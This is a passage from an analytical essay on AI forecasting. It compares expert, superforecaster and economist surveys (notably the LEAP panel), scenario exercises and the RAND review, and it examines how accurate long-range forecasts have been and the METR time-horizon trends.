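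The electrification of factories is the best precedent for AI agents. Early adopters of electricity often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the delay between adoption and productivity gains across American manufacturing at two to four decades. AI agents that handle invoices could follow a similar course. A firm may buy one in an afternoon but take years to change its approval rules, insurance and audits, and to find out who is liable when the agent pays the wrong supplier.

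However, electricity needed wires and new buildings, while a software company can offer an agent to every customer at once. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that very capable AI might help to deploy itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a firm can try a chatbot without committing to anything, but not let an agent move its money. Revenue figures weaken their case somewhat, because customers have been spending at least as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. But spending shows only that firms are buying AI, not that they have reorganized their work around it, and factories also bought electricity to run one large motor before they were redesigned to make full use of it.

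Fast progress in AI models doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their main claim is about what happens after a capability exists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had advanced faster over the preceding 18 months than most forecasters expected, but that is evidence about capability.

The strongest reply from Kokotajlo's side is that the slowness of ordinary firms may not matter. An AI company can use its own agents for research as soon as they work, without waiting for customers or auditors. If that research produces something far more capable, the electric motor precedent may no longer apply. So the two forecasts differ less about ordinary firms than about whether research inside a few companies can run far ahead of everyone else. In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, the two groups agreed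 that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that if such systems arrived and spread within a decade, the world would not be normal. Both sides would therefore expect the economy to look unchanged in 2026, so seeing this happen can't settle the dispute.

### Ten endings for policymakers

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five alternative scenarios. They differ mainly in whether automated research produces rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario lists its assumptions and then splits into two endings, so policymakers can test a measure against ten futures.

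In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run out of good training data, agents lose track of long tasks, and investment dries up. In 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. If the run disappoints, share prices crash, but cheap, modest AI tools spread widely and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases the weights of a similar model, and in December 2027 outsiders remove its safeguards. Hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments, mainly through the number of attacks rather than the hackers' skill. Governments respond by banning the open release of large models.

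Because CFG states its assumptions, a reader can see which have failed. In its scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, but Todd's review suggests otherwise. The scenario's wave of attacks with open models still resembles what Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026. It was therefore a useful warning even though its premise looked wrong, but a planner who relied on its dates would have been a year late.

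CFG also concludes that futures without disruption are unlikely. That may be true, but the stories can't establish it, because CFG chose them partly for their variety. If seven of the ten endings had gone badly, that would not mean the chance of a bad outcome was 70%. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is.

### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in April 2026, looked for a way to use both kinds of work. Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers checked and revised. They found AGI forecasting immature. No questions about AGI have resolved, so forecasters can't check their calibration. Tests of AI go out of date within about two years, and few outsiders examine the influential models. Even people in the same organisation who look at the same data reach very different conclusions.

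Some disagreements disappear once forecasters specify what they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

They recommend that governments use forecasts as material for scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to estimate how the probability of a disaster would change under each policy, because a minister can't tell from a 20% forecast alone whether a given policy would reduce the risk.

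The central bank's table shows how a probability helps the bank choose a rule. Suppose the only realistic futures are few agents and many agents with one shared model. The one-day hold has the lowest expected cost if the chance of many agents with one shared model is above about 2.4%. A ban has the lowest between about 0.8% and 2.4%, and having no rule does below that. The bank can work out these thresholds from the scenarios, but it needs a forecast to estimate the chance itself. The forecast doesn't have to be exact, since a range of 5% to 30% is enough to choose the hold.

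For developments whose timing nobody can predict, Sarma and colleagues propose triggers, which are observable events that oblige planners to reconsider. Examples include agents independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research. The right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should take effect when a dangerous capability appears, because waiting for damage would be too late, but employment policy can change after effects appear in the labour market.

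A trigger works only if the people who must act can see it. AI companies know best how much of their research is automated, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that competition may make the companies reluctant to share the figure. Labour statistics are public but slow to reveal a gradual loss of jobs. The review also mostly assumes that AI investment and progress continue, and it does not develop a scenario of long stagnation. A government that took all its triggers from the review would know when to speed up its preparations but would have no agreed sign for when to relax them.

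## Surveys of experts and trained forecasters

The central bank choosing a rule for invoice agents needed a rough probability that most of the agents would share one model. It could get that estimate by asking many informed people for a number and a reason, then asking them again as events unfold. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for AI since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

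### How the panel works

At launch, LEAP had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate, and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute plans to question them about once a month for three years, in rounds it calls waves. Panellists answer with probabilities, dates or ranges and explain their reasoning in writing. Their explanations in the first three waves came to 1.7 million words.

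The institute usually reports the median forecast, which can look like a consensus when there isn't one. In an early wave, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the project's launch paper, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement among experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A larger panel would make the median steadier without making its members more certain.

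### Nine months of rising expectations

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

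These averages compare the same people at both dates, so the rise isn't due to new panellists. But participants moved in both directions, with 15% raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level. Experts still considered level 8 the most likely, at 35%, compared with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

The institute also asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the work of every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast, which leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance by 2050.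 The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

### Harm and catastrophe

The next wave, in May and June 2026, covered risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median probabilities of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies an overall chance of roughly one in three by that year. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

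Superforecasters were the group most confident that AI would cause a disaster, but they were also the most optimistic about its overall effect. In the spring wave, 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive overall, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. These views are compatible because an event that kills more than 50 people can be as small as a single plane crash.

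LEAP defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause one under each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median estimates. The overall forecasts, which assume neither scenario, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

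| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| **By 2050** | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| **By 2100** | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The institute reports a "roughly 5x" increase in the probability of catastrophe under rapid progress. That ratio is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 medians differ about twelvefold. The gap in percentage points grows over time, from 0.92 by 2030 to 4 by 2050 and 8 by 2100.

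A fivefold gap between medians does not mean that the typical expert thinks rapid progress multiplies the risk by five. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.5%, 1% and 10% if progress is slow, and at 5%, 2% and 20% if it is rapid. The median rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%, but two of the three experts only doubled their estimates. The institute avoided this problem on another question by calculating each person's ratio before taking the median. It found that the median expert attributes about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

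Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a 2023 study by the institute, respondents who answered in percent gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered in odds and were shown examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. An answer of 0.08% is therefore less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. A LEAP researcher distinguished this problem from question wording in general and said the panel is running its own tests of both.

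In September 2026, the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models on similar questions. The median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' overall figure. The individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median forecast was for little change. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

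### Benefits

The following wave, in June and July 2026, asked the same panel about the benefits of rapid progress rather than the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median expert also expected US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Many panellists doubted that new drugs would be the main reason for fewer deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from patients.

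The expected economic gains were uneven. With rapid progress, the median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5% a year, more than double the recent trend. For emerging economies it was close to 6%, near their average in the 2000s. Some panellists thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, leaving poorer ones unable to develop through it as they have in the past. In most scenarios, average life satisfaction worldwide would rise only from 5.44 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, on a scale from 0 to 10.

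These benefits are hard to compare with the risks. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, so raising the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points means at least 32 million expected deaths by 2050, equal to nearly 30 years of the difference in deaths from the three diseases. But the three diseases are a small part of the possible gain, as the life expectancy forecasts show, and medians are poor inputs for this calculation because they don't reflect how high the highest estimates are. The comparison also assumes that faster progress would cause both differences.

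### Why a gap between forecasts is not an effect

Worlds with rapid AI progress would probably differ from worlds with slow progress in ways other than speed, so the table of catastrophe forecasts doesn't support the conclusion that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2050 from 5% to 1%.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the great powers race each other to build AI. Progress has an 80% chance of being rapid if they race and a 20% chance if they don't. The risk of catastrophe is 6% with a race, because militaries use AI hurriedly, and 1% without one, regardless of how fast AI progresses. A race is then under way in 80% of scenarios with rapid progress, so their average risk is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%. Only 20% of scenarios with slow progress have a race, so their average risk is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. An honest and perfectly informed forecaster would therefore report a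 5% risk if progress is rapid and a 2% risk if it is slow, even though slowing AI without stopping the race would not reduce the risk.

The gap between the forecasts can also be too small. If governments slow AI down mainly after near-disasters, many of the worlds with a slowdown will be ones where AI has already proved dangerous. The forecast of risk given a slowdown will then be higher than the risk in a world where AI slowed down for some other reason.

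LEAP's cybercrime forecasts seem to contain a gap of this kind. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, with rapid progress. The same experts, answering in May and June 2026, also gave different figures for 2026, $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. Advances made after 2026 can't cause losses in 2026, though faster progress in the second half of that year could explain part of the difference. The rest probably reflects the experts' inference that if AI advances rapidly by 2030, criminals are more likely to have already had better tools in 2026.

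One remedy is to add the missing causes to the question. In the race example, a forecaster who answered separately for each case would say 6% and 6% with a race and 1% and 1% without one, and the false effect would vanish. Ten such causes, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, far too many to put to a person. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes that AI forecasters could work through them, though nobody has shown how well this works and someone still has to think of the right causes. Researchers at the institute are testing AI forecasters on the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what it does.

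The institute describes its scenarios only as a way to "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. Panellists also argued that the gap exists because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, and both optimists and pessimists accepted this explanation. The argument is sensible, but the fivefold figure doesn't measure how much having less time to adapt matters.

### What economists expect

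*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate, more detailed survey on growth and work. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave an overall forecast for the US economy, then a forecast under each of three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. They also estimated the probability of each scenario.

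In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can work in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

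The table shows median forecasts for around 2050. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Annual growth, overall | Annual growth, rapid scenario | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economists** | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| **AI specialists** | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
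| **Superforecasters** | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| **Public** | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists thought AI was more likely than not to progress substantially, yet their overall growth forecast was barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. They most often explained this by slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected growth to stay below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, and unemployment to be about 6%, well below the 10.2% in Citrini's story.

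Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They started from a 7-point fall in labour force participation, from 62% to 55%, and subtracted the 2.8-point fall that economists expected in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 points, applied to 270 million adults, come to about 11 million people, which they rounded down. This is again a gap between two conditional forecasts, and they caution in a footnote that it is not a "cleanly identified causal effect".

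The figure of 10 million is far below Li and Bye's estimate that the chips available by the end of 2027 could run agents equal to at least 140 million full-time workers, but the two are compatible. Li and Bye calculated what the hardware could support, while the economists were forecasting how many Americans would leave the labour force after firms, customers and governments had responded. Still, an economist who has never considered the hardware estimate may be too confident. The economists did express some uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts and found about a one in seven chance that labour force participation would fall below 45%.

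### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues decomposed the variation in experts' long-run forecasts and concluded that most of it comes from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than about how capable AI will become. Cunningham had earlier argued that disagreement about capabilities matters more.

By a rough calculation from their results, disagreement about the effects of rapid progress changes growth forecasts more than disagreement about its probability. The middle half of economists put the chance of the rapid scenario between 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds about 1 percentage point to growth, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the overall growth forecast by 0.13 points. Suppose instead that two people both give the rapid scenario a 14% chance, but one expects growth of 3.5% in it, like the median economist, and the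 other expects 5.3%, like the median AI specialist. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.25 points, about twice as much. Individuals within each group differ more widely than the groups do, so the disagreement about effects is even larger.

If this is right, evidence from firms that have already adopted agents would do more to settle the argument than better AI models would.

The survey also asked respondents to estimate the effects of specific policies, which avoids some of the problems with scenarios because each estimate concerns a single change. In the rapid scenario, economists expected retraining for displaced workers to raise participation by 1 percentage point by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, reports that 71.8% of economists supported retraining but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law.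 A job guarantee had the support of 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of economists.

### Who answers

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147, about 3%, completed the survey. The survey took eight hours on average, and people willing to spend that long on AI forecasts may hold unusual views about AI. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less often published in top journals than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to responses from groups underrepresented by experience and continent, which changed the results little. Such weights can't correct for differences in interest or opinion that don't follow age or geography.

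More than a third of LEAP's experts work on AI policy, some of them at organisations such as Epoch AI and RAND that produce their own estimates and scenarios, so the panel is not a fully independent check on those kinds of evidence. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, though the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

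The forecasts seem to depend little on the mix of professions. In the first three waves, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of them (7.8%), compared with about 20 expected by chance. Superforecasters, whom the institute chose for accuracy rather than knowledge of AI, gave answers similar to the experts' on most questions, although Todd found that they had underestimated recent AI progress by more than the experts had. These comparisons cannot show what the people who declined to take part would have forecast.

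### What the questions meant

In November 2025, critics noticed that the institute had misreported one of LEAP's first results. Its launch post stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but so would one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would, and who reported the average.

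The institute corrected the paper and the post to report that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of its researchers defended the question, arguing that whether progress was "rapid" has no objective answer, but that the institute can score and reward predictions of the panel's later judgment. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities that add up to 100%, so their 14% for the rapid scenario isn't directly comparable with LEAP's 23%.

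Critics also objected that the slowest of the three scenarios already assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panellists could not choose anything slower. The researcher replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered every slower future, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The researcher added that more options would have made a long survey longer, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range. This defence is reasonable, but the "slow" column in the catastrophe table still doesn't describe a world in which AI stops improving.

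Short summaries cause further problems. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's post on a February 2026 wave lost the nuance of the full report. The headlines about a fivefold risk and AGI by 2050 also lose nuance, though each post gives the figures a reader needs to correct its headline.

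Another reader thought LEAP should try harder to find where experts disagree and rely less on their numbers, because experts may not be calibrated well enough for the numbers to be meaningful. A LEAP researcher replied that finding disagreements and collecting forecasts seemed closely related, since questions about points of disagreement are especially informative, and noted that the panel already collects written reasons. These help by showing, for instance, that some of the disagreement over catastrophe is about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

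### Few questions about many agents

LEAP's scenarios describe what AI systems can do in 2030 but not how widely they are adopted. A panellist who estimates the chance of a catastrophe under rapid progress must therefore guess how many agents will be running, whether they will share models and who will use them. Two panellists could both answer 5% while one imagines a single powerful system in a laboratory and the other imagines a billion mediocre agents in offices.

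Some questions relate more closely to the effects of deploying agents at scale. Respondents most often expected a major harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure. Those errors could include a fault that many agents share, but the question doesn't distinguish that from a fault in one badly built system. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when three companies would each be worth at least $10 billion with no more than five employees, which would probably require agents to do most of the work. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2032. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also mentions panellists who expected better agents to let companies raise revenue sharply without hiring.

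To study mass deployment, researchers could ask panellists to estimate the chance that, before 2030, a single fault in an AI model stops payments at 100,000 firms on the same day, first if 10 million agents are running and then if 100 million are. Any difference between the two estimates still couldn't be attributed to the number of agents alone, since a world with 100 million agents would differ in other ways from one with 10 million. But panellists would at least be considering the same scenarios.

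When a reader asked for forecasts of specific risks, a LEAP researcher said that the institute usually studies these in separate projects so that it can recruit people who know each risk well. The researcher added that later waves would include some risk questions. Experts on payments failures would include bank operations staff and engineers who have dealt with large outages, and few of them are likely to be on a panel of AI experts.

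## How accurate such forecasts have been

Recruiting specialists on payments failures would help only if specialists forecast better than other people. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied whether they do, mostly using forecasts of political events.

### Political forecasts over one to five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of events inside and outside their fields, mostly one, three or five years ahead. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compares their forecasts with what happened. The specialists struggled to beat either well-informed people from other fields or a rule that simply projected past frequencies. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several.

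In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the Long Now Foundation's summary of the book as showing that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". They also say that the original study did not show forecasting beyond five years to be futile, because it had no data on forecasts that long.

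IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, later ran a tournament in which teams forecast world events. Tetlock's team found people who were accurate year after year, the first superforecasters. According to the Long Now Foundation, the best teams collaborated well, gave extra weight to their best members and "extremized" the average by moving it further from 50%. If two forecasters start from even odds and each finds different evidence that doubles the odds of an event, each will say 67%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. But if both forecasters had found the same evidence, 67% would already be right. AI experts read many of the same reports, so extremizing their average could make it worse.

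Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so its results are good evidence of skill at short-range forecasting, but many of LEAP's questions concern 2040 or later.

### Ten years and more

Many old long-range forecasts exist, but they are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was close, at about 6.1 billion, but the forecast had no margin of error, so nobody can say whether it was correct. Other forecasts are hard to score because no agency still reliably measures what they predicted.

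Tetlock had a small set of forecasts without these problems. In 1988 and 1997 he asked some participants how likely it was that, within 5, 10 and 25 years, various countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. By 2022 he could score all the answers. The table gives average Brier scores across the three periods. Lower scores are better.

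| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes that happened within 25 years** | 12% | 23% |
| **Specialists' score** | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| **Other forecasters' score** | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons were clearly better than other forecasters, and their advantage did not come from warning about everything. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists on borders were not better than other forecasters. Errors also grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons when forecasts looked further ahead.

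The nuclear result rests on forecasts by four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen subjects that change slowly, and they concede that any predictability came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The spread of AI agents is fast and turbulent, so although the study shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, it does not show that anyone can do so for AI.

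They also checked whether forecasts for different periods were consistent with each other. A steady 10% risk in every five years comes to 41% over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵), but most people who began at 10% or more raised their later figures too little. LEAP's experts do well on this test, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Their median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. At a constant yearly risk, the 2030 figure implies about 1.6% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100.

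### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the closest thing to a track record for forecasts of AI risk. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

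The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results AI later achieved. The first three rows are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH score** | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| **MMLU score** | 25% | 7.2% |
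| **QuALITY score** | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| **Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every row. The four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all of them. Multiplying the probabilities in each column, which gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, therefore overstates how badly they did. The table is better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI than of four separate ones.

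The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. However, the typical participant did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method and none that it beat the trend method.

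The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but the most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than the rest. This is partly because 38 questions can't separate people who differ only slightly in skill. Still, neither optimists nor pessimists can cite these results as evidence that better forecasters agree with them.

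### Newer forecasts of AI progress

In its spring 2026 wave, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. To estimate it, METR records how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes.

When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

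Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was close to the average pace since 2019. But with recent models the horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, and at that pace it would have exceeded 6 hours. The experts' median was again lower than an extension of the recent trend.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's best-known figures use a 50% success rate, so a work week isn't directly comparable with 3.4 hours. But if the 80% horizon has grown at the same pace since May, it will be nearly 14 hours by the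 end of December, four times the experts' median. The writer Ramez Naam used other benchmark scores to estimate 26.7 hours for 1 September. Neither figure is a METR measurement, but the panel's forecast was almost certainly far too low.

Forecasting this number means predicting METR's methods as well as AI's abilities. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) very tentatively estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer. That change alone would have lifted the Mythos figure above all three medians. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of the horizon's growth rate are easier to test fairly than forecasts of its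 length.

Specialists close to the data have also made inaccurate forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made on 14 January, when the longest 50% horizon was about 5 hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours, or two and a half work weeks, by December. She may have overcorrected, but this is hard to judge because METR has too few long tasks for precise measurements and its November test used a different set of tasks.

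Mistakes have gone in the other direction too, since measured progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted.

### What one outcome can show

LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

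The 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, but one score is weak evidence of whether 60% was the right probability. The proof was only 1.5 times as likely under a 90% forecast as under a 60% forecast. It was six times as likely under 60% as under 10%, which is stronger evidence but still far from conclusive. One outcome can refute a forecast of 0% or 100%. For any other forecast, the strength of the evidence depends on how much the competing forecasts differed.

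The date of the proof is more informative than the fact that one was found. LEAP began in June 2025, and if the chance was the same each year, a 60% probability by the end of 2040 implies only about 8% by November 2026. Experts who expected AI to keep improving presumably put most of the probability in later years, so their implied figure for 2026 was probably even lower. Again, they seem to have expected slower progress than occurred. A question only about 2040 can't show this, because a proof in 2039 would have earned the same score.

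### From capabilities to social effects

Almost all the AI forecasts that researchers have scored concern test results, which are numerical and available quickly. The 2022 tournament included questions on labour force participation in rich countries, but these don't resolve until 2030. There is very little direct evidence on whether people who are good at forecasting AI capabilities are also good at forecasting what society does with them.

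Test results can already be a poor guide to ordinary work inside an AI company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared his reconstructed test horizon of 26.7 hours with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, it was 133 times OpenAI's horizon on real tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he matches the models properly. Critics have also objected that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody can do 15% of the tasks, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%.

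Other tests also find a gap, though a smaller one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who predicted the benchmark scores perfectly could still have badly overestimated how much work firms would hand to agents.

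Tetlock's long-range study gives some reason to doubt that skill carries over. Knowledge of the subject helped specialists forecast nuclear weapons but not borders, even though both groups were forecasting the behaviour of states. There is another hint in the 2022 tournament, where the same participants who underestimated AI's performance on tests overestimated carbon capture, which depended on investors and construction as well as engineering. This is only one comparison, between two very different technologies, but it fits the argument that diffusion is slower than invention.

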